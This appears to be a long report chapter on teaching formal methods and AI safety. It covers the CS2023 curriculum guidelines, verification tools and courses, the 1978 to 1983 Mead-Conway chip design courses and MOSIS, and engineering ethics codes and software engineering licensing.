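CS2023 places formal methods in three optional units, two under programming languages and one under software engineering. It also leaves them out of the second tier of hours, which it recommends to departments that want to treat an area in depth. They get hours only in a sample advanced course on implementing programming languages, which spends five of its 44 hours on formal semantics and five on formal development methods. The sample course in software engineering has seven hours on professional ethics and none on formal methods.

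The core includes some of the groundwork. Every student should learn logic and proof techniques in mathematics. The material on software documentation mentions preconditions, postconditions and invariants, which are statements of what must hold before, after and throughout a piece of code. The core also includes an hour on software verification and validation, but most of it is about testing, so a student could cover all of this without proving anything about a program.

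The software engineering committee says it wanted material that students would not pick up elsewhere and that would be relevant "immediately upon graduation, rather than at some future point in their careers". Formal methods fail the second test as long as few employers use them, and few employers will use them while hardly any applicants know how. There was also less room, because the task force deliberately kept the core small, as ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI's *Executive Summary* (2024) notes. CS2023 has 270 core hours, down from 308 in CS2013, when formal methods were already optional. An outline from the 2001 round, *SE. Software Engineering*, includes "concepts of formal verification" in a compulsory six-hour unit, alongside testing and quality assurance. The guidelines have therefore given the subject less weight since 2001, even though its tools have improved greatly.

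CS2023, the computer science curriculum guidelines from ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI, gives artificial intelligence 12 core hours, up from 10 in CS2013. Four of those hours go to machine learning and three to applications and social impact. Those three hours have to cover a worked application, image generators, language models, ethics, fairness, trust, privacy, sustainability, and human oversight and regulation. The core topics don't include alignment (making a system pursue what people intend) or any way of proving a property of a trained network. The closest item is a line on "how to deal with underspecified or ill-posed problems", which a lecturer could turn into a lesson on specification. The three organizations expected the AI chapter to age quickly, so they tell teachers to keep up with advances themselves.

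ABET's accreditation criteria for computer science in the mid-2020s require at least 40 semester credits of computing, with substantial coverage of algorithms, theory, programming languages and software development, and at least 15 credits of mathematics, including discrete mathematics. They also require some teaching on secure computing and on the effects of computing on society. They don't mention formal methods or AI safety. A department could count a formal methods course toward the theory requirement, but accreditation gives it no reason to introduce one.

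### AI safety courses and textbooks

Lecturers who want to teach AI safety now have material for a full course. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook of about 500 pages for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates. It covers catastrophic risks, the monitoring and robustness of AI systems, alignment, ethics, game theory and governance. None of its chapter or section titles mentions proof or formal verification.

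The book does have a chapter of about 60 pages on safety engineering. Students learn to count reliability in "nines" (99.9 per cent is three nines), to build in redundancy, and to draw fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers use these techniques to reduce and estimate risk without needing a formal specification. Leaving out a long treatment of proof is defensible in a book about advanced AI, because including one might suggest that much can already be proved about the largest models, which nobody can yet do.

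Courses on governance have less to do with proof. In *AI Governance in Higher Education*, Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025) propose a semester that combines technical foundations with ethics, law and policy. They sort AI failures by whether the fault lies in the data, the goal, how the system generalises, the people using it or the oversight. A goal failure occurs when a system does what people specified instead of what they wanted. Understanding this would help a law student read a company's safety claim critically, though not check a proof. Weuts and colleagues also complain that engineers, lawyers and social scientists each learn their own part of the subject and seldom meet.

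Proof is a larger part of a course that Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues teach at Stanford on validating safety-critical systems. Three of the twelve chapters in their textbook, *Algorithms for Validation*, cover reachability, which means computing every state a system could get into and checking that none is unsafe. Another covers writing specifications. The course belongs to aeronautics as well as computer science, and the methods suit aircraft and other machines whose motion engineers can describe with equations.

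These are only three examples, but they follow the technical divide described in the previous section. Students who learn about the risks of very large models are taught little about proof, and the courses that do teach proof apply it to small controllers. A student would need both kinds of training to judge when a safety claim about an AI product can properly be called proved.

### Whether lack of training is the obstacle

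Specialists in formal methods tend to blame education for the slow spread of their subject. Broy, Brucker and colleagues, in *Does Every Computer Scientist Need to Know Formal Methods?*, cite the 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods, which gathered the opinions of more than a hundred specialists. About seven in ten said that engineers' lack of proper training limits adoption in industry, making it the most common answer. The organisers of a workshop at ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, wrote in 2026 that many industries report a shortage of specialists to hire. Petre goes further and says that the bottleneck is a shortage of trained people, not a lack of tools or demand.

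Interviews with people who use the tools suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who prove programs correct, for about an hour each, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Nineteen said that the work needs a lot of expertise and that this hinders adoption. Twelve mentioned a steep learning curve, and nine said that verification requires a different way of thinking from ordinary programming.

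Sixteen, however, complained that automated verifiers are slow, and thirteen that the tools are immature. Twelve raised the problem of keeping proofs up to date when the code changes. Ten questioned whether the benefits justify the cost, one of them calling verification "ridiculously expensive". These complaints came from people who already had the training. Nearly half of the 30 were students, mostly doctoral, and 17 help develop tools they use, so if anything they should be more patient with the tools than an ordinary developer. A university course could make verification easier to learn, but it would not make a verifier faster or remove the work of updating proofs after a product changes.

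Many of the specialists in the 2020 survey teach the subject, so they also had an interest in the answer they gave. Lack of training is probably a real obstacle, because so many of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees raised it without being given a list of options. Petre's stronger claim, that tools are not a bottleneck, doesn't fit what the users say.

### What happens in the classroom

Interested students can evidently learn the material. Läufer, Mertin and Thiruvathukal (2024) sorted 32 recent courses on formal methods by the main tool each one uses, and described their own course for advanced undergraduates and graduate students. Their course uses TLA+, a language for describing how a system may change from one step to the next. Students first write down the rules of a puzzle and let a program search for a solution. They then work on the control logic of a microwave oven and state what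 the oven must never do and what it must eventually do. About 84 per cent of the students reported a positive experience. The class was small, though, and enjoying the course doesn't show that students will use its methods at work years later.

*CAFÉ, an automated feedback tool to approach Formal Methods* (Brieven, Labrahimi Kasdaoui and Donnet, 2026) describes a first-year programming course at the University of Liège in Belgium that spends about a third of its schedule on loop invariants, one of the central ideas in formal methods. A loop is code that repeats, and its invariant is a statement that holds on every repetition.

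Suppose a program must find the largest number in the list 4, 7, 2, 9. It examines the numbers one at a time and records the position of the largest so far. The invariant is "the recorded position holds the largest of the numbers examined". This is true at the start, when the program has examined only the 4. If it is true before a step, it is true afterwards, because the program compares the next number with the largest so far and updates the position if the new number is larger. The invariant is therefore still true when the program has examined all four numbers, so the recorded position then holds the largest number in the list. The same reasoning applied to the water tank in the previous section, where every good level led only to good levels.

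Students in Liège express the invariant as a diagram before they write any code, and software marks both. Each of the three exercises counts for 2 per cent of the final grade. In a later course, students translate their diagrams into formal logic, and those who draw good diagrams tend to write good formal invariants. This correlation doesn't show that the diagrams helped, because able students would probably do well at both. A fair test would compare these students with others who had never drawn the diagrams.

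Motivating students may be harder than teaching them the skills. In *Software is Infrastructure*, Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) report from nearly a decade of teaching that the vast majority of their students do not understand why a mathematical approach deserves attention. One example they offer to change students' minds is a short program that computes the factorial of a number n, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. The program looks almost identical in Haskell and OCaml, but for 30 the Haskell version gives the correct 33-digit answer and the OCaml version gives a wrong 18-digit one. The error occurs because OCaml's ordinary integers have a maximum size, which the program exceeds without warning.

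This would make a good first lesson for engineers who will work with AI, and it takes about five minutes to demonstrate. The program follows the textbook definition exactly, and someone could prove it correct for mathematical integers, but the proof would not apply to the machine's integers.

### Whether every computer scientist needs it

Critics of the CS2023 curriculum guidelines want formal methods to be compulsory. Broy and colleagues reject the statement that "we cannot state that every computer science graduate will need" them in a career. They compare the subject with databases, since every student learns how a database stores and manages data even though many graduates will never work on one. They also argue that writing software always involves turning an informal wish into a formal text, the program, and that students should learn to do this systematically.

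Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, are a closer parallel to verified software than databases, which a great many ordinary programs use. Almost every programmer depends on compilers, but CS2023 leaves most of how to build one optional, and its committees could reasonably treat verified software the same way. Amazon Web Services spent four years building a verified engine that decides who may access what on its cloud. Petre reports that it replaced the old engine in 2024 without incident and ran three times as fast. Amazon employs specialists for such work, and its customers benefit without knowing any formal methods.

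Broy and colleagues also argue that programmers already use formal methods without noticing. Type systems, which stop a program from adding a name to a number, are mathematical checks, and so are the warnings that an editor shows about missing values. This is true, but it supports the opposing view equally well. If the most successful formal methods are those that programmers can use without special training, researchers could do more good by building such tools than by changing degrees.

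The curriculum chairs had also asked whether formal methods were just for safety-critical industry. CS2023 lists distributed systems among the areas that formal methods serve well, which suggests a wider use. Ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues collected testimony from industry representatives in Europe, Asia and the Americas, in fields including online shopping and the machines that print chips. The representatives value graduates' ability to abstract and reason mathematically, whatever their companies make. Their view deserves weight, although ter Beek and colleagues were arguing for the subject, and people who already use formal methods are not a typical sample of employers.

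Petre says that teaching formal methods need not displace other engineering topics. In Liège, a third of an introductory course goes on invariants, but students are learning to write loops during those hours and would have needed much of the time anyway. A separate compulsory course of 40 hours would be harder to fit in, because it would equal about 15 per cent of the whole CS2023 core. In *The Role of Formal Methods in Computer Science Education*, ter Beek, Broy and Dongol (2024) argue that the guidelines should give formal methods an area of their own in place of scattered optional topics. This would make the subject more visible, but would also invite the objection that it takes time from other topics. Spreading it across existing courses takes less extra teaching time and is easier to reverse, as UNSW's experience suggests.

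The case for teaching every student to read and write a simple specification is much stronger than the case for teaching them all to prove programs correct, which is weak on present evidence. People who never prove anything still commission software, review it and decide whether to believe its makers' claims. A few hours in the core curriculum would be enough to teach simple specifications, but future designers of pumps, vehicles and the sandboxes around AI agents need a full course in formal methods.

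### From proving to specifying

AI that writes proofs strengthens this division, because it reduces the work of proving but still leaves people to judge whether the machine proved the right thing. Users of verification tools already had trouble with this before AI took over much of the proving. One of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees called transcribing the user's intent "the bottleneck", and another said that "specifications are harder to understand than the code". Eight interviewees hoped that AI would help to write specifications and proofs. However, twelve named doing the proof as one of the hardest parts of the work, so in 2025 the difficulty had not moved entirely to the specification.

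Understanding a technical standard can take more work than proving properties of the system it describes, as a study of mobile phone security found. When a phone connects to a 5G network, it and its home network agree on a secret key, following a procedure in a published standard. *It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team proved properties of that procedure. Most of the effort, several person-months, went into understanding the standard. Writing the mathematical model was comparatively quick, and the proofs took some further person-months. The team found a flaw that could have led a network to charge one customer for another's use. An AI that did the proofs would have saved the months spent on them, but somebody would still have had to work out what hundreds of pages of prose meant.

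Students would have to practise writing specifications, and a program that sorts a list of numbers is a small example. A beginner might write "the output is in increasing order", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. If the beginner adds that the output must be as long as the input, a program can still turn 3, 1, 2 into 7, 8, 9. If every number in the output must also occur in the input, it can still return 1, 1, 1, provided the order allows ties. A verifier would accept a proof that each of these faulty programs meets its specification. A specification describes sorting only if it also requires each number to occur equally often in both lists.

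Generative AI gives lecturers another reason to set such exercises. ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI warn that it is making existing methods of assessment ineffective, and proofs are especially easy for students to hand over because the AI can use the checker to confirm when it has succeeded. A lecturer could instead give students a program with a valid proof and a faulty specification, and ask them what could go wrong. An AI can attempt that too, so students would have to answer in an examination room or in conversation.

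Dropping proving from the course altogether would be a mistake. People often discover that a specification is wrong by trying and failing to prove something from it. Twelve of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees cited finding errors in code or specifications as an example of successful verification. Students who have never struggled with a proof may also trust one too readily. They need to do a few by hand, as engineering students calculate the forces in a simple frame before they use software for a building.

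The draft that Petre's group is circulating allows for this balance. Its six learning outcomes are that students should be able to explain what correctness means, explain why it helps to specify a system before building it, write rigorous specifications, judge by proof whether a system meets its specification, construct proofs, and use tools. Half of these are about understanding and writing specifications, and AI has done least to reduce the need for these skills. None of the teaching studies compares a course built around specification with one built around proof, so a department that makes the change now would be relying on the argument alone.

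## The chip design courses of 1978 to 1983

The best-known case of a design method spreading through university teaching comes from microchips. Conway (2000) recalls in *The M.I.T. 1978 VLSI System Design Course* that in the mid-1970s it took several months to a year to design a complex digital chip, with a team of architects, logic designers, circuit designers, layout designers and manufacturing experts. Most of these people worked for chip manufacturers. By 1982, more than a hundred universities were teaching students to design their own chips within a single course.

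Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, and Lynn Conway, a computer designer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), led this change. Their new way of designing chips spread from a research group into ordinary practice within a few years, which is what advocates of provably safe AI would like to achieve with their own methods. Mead and Conway's method didn't prove that a chip was correct, and formal verification of chips came about separately.

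### Rules on two pages

Manufacturers build a chip by printing layers of wiring onto silicon. Each factory had its own rules for how narrow and how close together wires could be, and these often filled 40 pages or more. Each new manufacturing process came with new rules, so designers had to redraw their layouts.

In early 1977 Conway replaced the lengths in these books with ratios, as she explains in her memoir, *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* (Conway, 2012). The designer draws everything in multiples of one length, λ (lambda), and gives λ a value only when the chip goes to a factory. Metal wires, for example, are 3λ wide, and wires of polysilicon, a form of silicon that conducts, are 2λ wide. The whole set of rules took up two pages. For the first student chips λ was 3 micrometres, which made the wires 9 and 6 micrometres wide. The following year λ was 2.5 micrometres, so the same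 drawing would have produced wires 7.5 and 5 micrometres wide, on a chip about 30 per cent smaller in area.

Mead and Conway also simplified the circuits. In the manufacturing process they chose, a transistor, which acts as a switch, forms wherever a polysilicon wire crosses a wire in the silicon below. Students drew the polysilicon wires in red and the wires below them in green. If two red wires cross one green wire, current flows along the green wire only when both switches are on, which is the logical operation "and". A student who understood this could start designing without a background in device physics.

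The simpler rules wasted some space on the chip because they had to be loose enough for many factories. Conway thought this was worthwhile. The number of components on a chip was doubling roughly every two years, so a designer who finished early could move to the next, finer process while competitors were still compacting their layouts.

### From draft chapters to a shared production run

New design methods usually spread slowly between practitioners, and textbooks and courses appear after industry has adopted them. *The MPC Adventures* (Conway, 1982), the text of a January 1981 lecture, describes a deliberate attempt to reverse that order. Conway and Mead began writing *Introduction to VLSI Systems* in August 1977. (VLSI, very large-scale integration, means putting very many transistors on one chip.) That autumn, lecturers at Caltech and Berkeley taught from the first three chapters. Two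 more universities used a five-chapter draft in spring 1978, and a full draft existed by the summer. The lecturers reported problems over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and Conway and Mead corrected the text between terms.

In autumn 1978 Conway taught the first course based on the whole book, at MIT, to 32 students and nine auditors. She lectured for seven weeks, then the students spent seven weeks designing chips. On 6 December she sent 19 designs to PARC, where her colleagues merged them into a single layout to split the cost of manufacture. Hewlett-Packard made the chips, which went back to MIT on 18 January. One student's memory system worked completely. Another student, Guy Steele, had designed an entire microprocessor, but it failed because of three small wiring errors. Some of the students' design mistakes showed Conway where the book had left out a rule or a topic.

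Conway, one of the method's inventors, had taught the course successfully herself. To find out whether others could teach it, she turned her lecture notes into an instructor's guide with a course outline, full lectures and homework. Her colleagues filmed a short course and used the tapes to train university lecturers in summer 1979. The published textbook arrived just in time for the autumn term.

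PARC then promised these lecturers that it would manufacture every design their students submitted by a fixed date. The designs would share a production run called MPC79 (MPC stands for "multi-project chip"). Students could copy standard parts, such as the circuits that connect a chip to the outside world, from a common library. A senior academic told PARC's director that Conway was "crazy" and that the run would embarrass Xerox, but the director let it go ahead. PARC organised a second run, MPC580, the following spring.

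| Stage | Institutions | Designers | Designs | Time to finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT course, autumn 1978 | 1 | 32 students | 19 | about 6 weeks |
| MPC79, autumn 1979 | 12 | 124 | 82 | 29 days |
| MPC580, spring 1980 | 15 | more than 250 | 171 | about 6 weeks |

A prototype normally cost $15,000 to $20,000 to manufacture and took three or four months. Conway puts the cost in MPC79 at a few hundred dollars per design. This is plausible because the 82 designs shared two sets of masks, the stencils used in printing. Two runs at the normal price, divided by 82, come to about $370 to $490 per design.

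About 12 universities offered the course in 1979–80 and more than 80 in 1980–81, according to Conway's lecture. Ken Shepard, an engineer at Columbia University, puts the number at 113 in 1982 in a commentary published with Conway's memoir. The book eventually sold around 70,000 copies.

### MOSIS

PARC and Hewlett-Packard could not keep making chips for universities indefinitely. Chuck House, a former Hewlett-Packard executive, recalls in another of the commentaries that the company's laboratory closed its production line to universities when requests multiplied after MPC79. The military research agency DARPA took over the cost. In 1980 PARC handed its system to the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California, which opened a permanent service called MOSIS in early 1981.

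MOSIS at first served only some universities. *MOSIS* (Cohen, 1981) said that for the time being only DARPA's own research community could use the service, though other government-sponsored projects might gain access by special arrangement. According to MOSIS 2.0, the service's present-day successor, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) jointly extended it in 1985 to universities that taught chip design. MOSIS 2.0 reports 1,706 designs in the year to June 1985. The total for the 1980s was 12,201, according to a DARPA table reproduced in *MOSIS in the 1980s* (2025).

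MOSIS cost about $9 million in one twelve-month period in 1987–88, roughly three-quarters of it for fabrication, according to Good Science Project's *MOSIS the 1980s DARPA Silicon Broker*. By 1988 a researcher could have a small chip made for as little as $258. About 98 per cent of the customers had funding from DARPA, the NSF or the Department of Defense, and investors familiar with the service did not think it would make a good private company. The public therefore kept paying for it long after the method had been shown to work. USC Viterbi's *MOSIS Free-Chips-for-Students Program Nears Quarter Century Mark* (2005) quotes the view that many courses "would not have been offered without MOSIS".

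### Why the method spread

The rules were short enough to leave half the course free for a project. If students had needed the whole term to learn 40 pages of one factory's rules, they would have designed nothing, and would have had to learn a new set of rules for the next factory.

Students could then test the finished chip on a bench, so they and their lecturers did not have to rely on anyone's opinion of the method. Engineers who specialised in one stage of design thought the rules far too crude to work. News of Steele's microprocessor attracted other universities even though the chip had three errors. Results also came quickly enough for Conway to improve the course before the next one began.

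Access to chip manufacturing also established a technical standard. PARC accepted designs only in a file format called CIF, so every university that wanted chips adopted it without a committee having to require it. The common format also let universities share useful design software. This suggests that education and technical standards can work as a single channel when the same service supports both.

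Public money mattered most for keeping the courses going. Xerox and Hewlett-Packard supported the early runs, although DARPA had already funded the ARPANET and related research at Caltech. After MPC79, DARPA put tens of millions of dollars into chip design research. Money alone would probably not have been enough, since Good Science Project notes that DARPA's other computing infrastructure projects of the period did not all succeed.

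Employers also wanted the skill. *Interfaces Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence* (Kuan and West, 2021) describes large manufacturers whose manual design work could not keep up as components shrank. Hewlett-Packard and the computer maker DEC ran the course for their own staff, and other firms bought a version on videotape, which suggests that designers were scarce. Graduates could also start companies. Jim Clark, a Stanford professor who learned chip design at PARC, submitted a graphics chip to MPC79 and went on to found Silicon Graphics around it.

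One case cannot show how much each of these conditions contributed. No comparable group of universities received the textbook but not the chips. The remark about courses that would not have existed without MOSIS is the closest to such a comparison, and it came from a publication of the university that ran the service.

### The dispute over credit

Some engineers think that Mead and Conway receive too much credit. The Computer History Museum's *1967* shows that companies had been using software to help design chips from standard arrangements of transistors since that year. Others point out that the textbook taught the wrong technology, NMOS, which was the leading manufacturing process of the time but was soon replaced by CMOS. At a conference panel on the book's legacy, reported in Tech Design Forums' *DATE*, Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli of Berkeley criticised "silicon compilers", programs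 that generated layouts automatically and that Mead helped to commercialise. He said that their chips were too big to compete and that they lacked optimisation, which later design software supplied.

Conway concedes part of this in her memoir. She names several industrial engineers who developed the underlying circuits, and says most of what the method needed was already "all around us". She claims credit for choosing what to keep, inventing the scalable rules and building a system that let thousands of people use them. House supports her on the last point, and reports that the Stanford engineer Jim Gibbons considers her the singular force behind the manufacturing arrangements. House and Gibbons are friendly witnesses, since their comments appeared alongside her memoir.

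Antun Domic, who criticised the book's technical choices at the same panel, is a better witness. In an interview with EDACafe (2013) he nonetheless said that the courses produced "the generation of designers" who had worked in the industry for the following 30 years. The critics are probably right that industry would have found better design methods without Mead and Conway, but their objections barely weaken the claim that the courses trained many people quickly. The objections also suggest that a course can succeed even if its techniques soon go out of date, provided that students learn a way of thinking they can apply to the next technology.

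### How provable safety compares

Someone could now write something like the two pages of rules for small controllers. The rules might require a student to state the range of every input, keep the network small enough for a verifier, write the output limits in VNN-LIB, and add a monitor and a backup controller. VNN-LIB is the common language for such specifications and could serve the purpose that CIF did. Lecturers would still have to test the rules on students and revise them, as Conway did. Nobody could write such rules for large language models today, because even the specification is missing.

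The comparison is weaker than it looks, even for small controllers. A chip designer could ignore physics because a factory had agreed to manufacture any layout that followed the rules. A student designing an infusion pump controller needs a similar guarantee about the range of readings that patients will produce. A hospital or sensor manufacturer might provide one for a single device, but each new use would need its own.

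Growing complexity also affects the two fields differently. Carlo Séquin, who taught one of the first courses at Berkeley, recalls in his commentary on the memoir that engineers dismissed the early computer-generated layouts as "toy examples". Human experts did better on small circuits, but the automatic method did better once circuits became too complex to lay out by hand. Verified software could follow the same path if AI writes more code than people can review. Neural networks, however, become harder to verify as they grow.

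Feedback is the condition that provable safety seems to meet most easily. A student today can run a proof checker on a laptop and often get an answer within minutes, while the students of 1979 waited 29 days. But testing a chip reveals mistakes that its designer never thought of, and a student won't learn from a proof checker that the specification is wrong.

The closest equivalent to MPC79 would be a service that tests students' proved systems on physical equipment. Each class could submit a controller with its specification and proof by a fixed date. The service would run the controllers on real pumps, tanks or small vehicles, have a red team attack them, and return a report within a month. ARIA already has a red team attack the work of researchers it funds, but that is much more limited than a service open to any class. Funding need not be the obstacle, since MOSIS's $9 million a year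 would be roughly $23 million at today's prices, in the same range as the £22 million that ARIA is spending on cybersecurity.

The condition of employer demand is much further from being met. The Mead-Conway method let small teams build products they could not otherwise have built. A proof of safety usually adds work to a product that a company can already sell, and the buyer may see no difference. Amazon employs verification specialists, and makers of aircraft or medical devices have reasons to do the same, but most software companies can hire graduates who have never written a specification without losing customers. That could change if checking AI-written code by hand becomes the slowest part of development, because companies would then save money by asking for proofs. Otherwise the demand would have to come from outside the company, through professional rules, contracts or the law.

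## Codes of ethics and licensing for engineers

A code of ethics advises engineers how to behave, while a licensing law can bar them from the work. Civil engineers have both, but computing has plenty of codes and hardly any licences. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist at Boston University, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI researchers need no licence to practise and may never meet the people their work affects most.

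### The ACM code

The best-known code in computing belongs to the ACM, the society that also helps write the curriculum guidelines. ACM (2018) updated it for the first time since 1992. Under the code, computing professionals should take "extraordinary care" to "identify and mitigate potential risks in machine learning systems". If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should either reassess those risks frequently while the system is in use or not deploy it. They should report signs of danger, and may have to "blow the whistle" if their managers do nothing.

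The code doesn't mention mathematical proof, but two of its rules could support its use. Members should follow "generally accepted best practices" unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. If makers of small controllers came to treat proving output limits as normal practice, this rule would cover it without amendment. Members must also be honest about what a system can do. An engineer who tells a hospital that the company has proved a pump's dose limit, knowing that the company has only tested it, already breaks the code.

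AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, adapted its code of ethics from the ACM's. AAAI can end a person's membership under its rules of conduct, but this does not stop the person from building AI.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading the ACM code affects ethical decisions. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined joining a company as its lead developer. About half, chosen at random, were told that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others were told that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 brief scenarios, most of them based on dilemmas that programmers had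 posted online, and for each chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

The researchers found that seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, among either students or professionals. In one scenario, a developer could copy company data to a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84 per cent would have stayed late, whether or not they had seen the code. Another scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write software that evades a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

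This is good evidence that giving someone the code has no large effect, but groups of about 50 are too small to detect a modest one. If the code had changed one answer in ten, the experiment would probably have missed it. The biggest gap among professionals was on a question about intellectual property, where 71 per cent of those who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 50 per cent of the others. A gap that size can easily arise by chance among eleven questions, and it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Participants also reported only what they would do when given two choices. Studies of codes in other fields have had mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code.

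A single questionnaire also could not reproduce the effect of years in a profession whose members know the code and expect one another to follow it. Computing is far from being such a profession. Only 51 of the 105 professionals had heard of the ACM, and only 39 knew that it had a code. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that updating the code was admirable, but that the profession now had to find out what does promote ethical behaviour.

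Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked about news stories. None of them said they would have written the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow such news may just care more about ethics, but lecturers could easily test whether teaching the case changes decisions.

### How an engineering licence works

In the United States, individual states license engineers. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, computer scientists who led an ACM inquiry into the subject, describe the process in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM). Under the model law that the National Society of Professional Engineers promotes, a candidate first takes an accredited four-year degree and passes an eight-hour examination on the fundamentals of engineering. After four years of suitable work, the candidate takes a second examination,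 on professional practice, and needs recommendations from licensed engineers.

Much of the licence's force comes from the requirement that a licensed engineer sign certain designs. Before a company can build a road or a public building, it usually has to submit the design to a state agency with that engineer's signature and seal. Only the engineer who signs needs a licence, however many people worked on the design. The state can fine that engineer or withdraw the licence if the work is incompetent.

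The 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people, clarified how much responsibility engineers take on when they seal a design. The original drawings hung both walkways from the same long steel rods. The steel fabricator instead hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which roughly doubled the load on the upper walkway's joints, and the engineers approved the change without calculating its effect. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) recounts how the engineer in charge argued that each person in the process was responsible for their own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this argument and held that whoever seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Missouri later revoked the licences of two of the engineers.

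A licence also changes how courts judge mistakes. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may decide that everyone in a trade has been careless, but in a malpractice case it has to compare the defendant's conduct with what competent members of the profession customarily do, relying on expert witnesses. Knight and Leveson report that American courts have consistently refused to treat software engineers' mistakes as malpractice, because software engineering is not a licensed profession.

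Many engineers never need a licence. Nearly every state exempts those who work for industrial companies, and federal employees are exempt too. In 2001 about 40 per cent of civil engineers had licences, but only 10 per cent of electrical engineers did. A civil engineer often has to submit a design to a public agency, while an electrical engineer is more likely to work for a manufacturer that is responsible for its own products.

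### Disasters and the first licensing laws

Two disasters feature prominently in the history of these laws. The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction on 29 August 1907 and killed 75 workers. Its engineers had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating the bridge's weight. In the weeks before the collapse, staff on site measured growing bends in the steel members that carried the heaviest compression. The site engineer travelled to New York to see Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, who telegraphed the bridge company to add no more load, but the work did not stop in time.

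A royal commission blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and the company's chief designer. It also found that engineers did not yet know enough about large steel columns to design such a bridge economically, though they could have made it safe by using much more metal. Developers of large language models have a similar gap in their knowledge, but no comparable way to compensate for it.

Canadian provinces began to regulate engineers strictly in 1920, thirteen years after the Quebec Bridge collapsed, so the collapse can't have been the only reason. Engineers also wanted the status and protection from competition that doctors and lawyers had. Wyoming passed the first American licensing law in 1907 because untrained people were submitting poor maps with their applications for water rights.

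The link between disaster and licensing is much closer in Texas. On 18 March 1937 natural gas that had leaked beneath a school in New London exploded and killed about 300 children and teachers. The gas had no smell, so nobody had noticed the leak. The state soon required suppliers to add an odour to gas, and that same year it passed a law allowing only licensed people to call themselves engineers.

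The odour rule probably did more than the licensing law to prevent another disaster like New London. It required a specific, existing remedy that any supplier could apply. A licence helps when no single remedy will work and someone competent has to judge each case. Even then, its benefit depends on what the profession knows, as the royal commission's remark about columns suggests.

### The attempt to license software engineers

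Texas's engineering board voted in June 1998 to add software engineering to the specialities it licenses, according to *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* in Communications of the ACM. There was no suitable examination, so applicants used a waiver. It let engineers skip the tests if they had at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, and enough licensed colleagues vouched for them. Opponents warned that companies would leave the state, but the article's author, who had advised the board, knew of no evidence that any had. Few engineers applied, and by May 2002 Texas had 44 licensed software engineers.

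The ACM began working with the IEEE Computer Society in 1993 to develop software engineering as a profession. Both societies agreed to help write a licensing examination, according to a contemporary article in Communications of the ACM. But in May 1999 the ACM's council declared that licensing was premature and would do little to improve software quality. In June 2000 it withdrew from the societies' joint committee, which it thought had become too concerned with licensing.

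The ACM council explained in Communications of the ACM that the public would take a licence as an authoritative statement that its holder could produce reliable software, and that nobody knew enough to give that assurance. Some members disagreed. One wrote to the magazine that licensing in traditional engineering was based on accountability to the public, and that the ACM should have supported this principle.

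Knight and Leveson's inquiry gave more practical reasons. The general examination covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few programmers study. Examiners had switched entirely to multiple-choice questions after candidates challenged their marks in court, and the inquiry doubted that such questions could measure someone's ability to design safety-critical software. A typical examination took three years to update. Above all, a licence would have missed the people it was meant for, because the exemption for company employees would have covered virtually everyone who writes safety-critical software.

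From 2007, NSPE, two IEEE organisations and the Texas board worked towards a national licensing examination in software engineering. Ten state boards wrote letters in support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first offered the examination in 2013. By early 2018, 81 candidates had taken it over five sittings, according to NCEES, and the council's board decided to drop it after April 2019.

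NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that 15 people took the annual software engineering examination for the first time in April 2017, compared with 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering and 317 for chemical engineering. Tim Miller, who ran the examinations, said that few people with software engineering degrees took the fundamentals test that comes first, and that it is hard to attract candidates when state boards don't regulate the work. IEEE-USA also blamed the fundamentals test, and directed software engineers who could pass it to the computer engineering examination.

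The low number of candidates for the software examination is strong evidence that software engineers won't seek a licence they don't need, but much weaker evidence about a compulsory licence. Most candidates could already do the same work without passing the examination, and few chemical engineers would take a long examination without a practical reason either.

### Sharma's proposal for AI engineers

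The idea has returned with AI. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, the surgeon Dana Suskind (2025) wants AI engineers to take an oath as doctors do. An oath alone is a short code of ethics, and McNamara and colleagues' results give little reason to expect much from it. Sharma also compares AI engineers to doctors but proposes the whole apparatus of an established profession. A witness cited her paper at a US Senate subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

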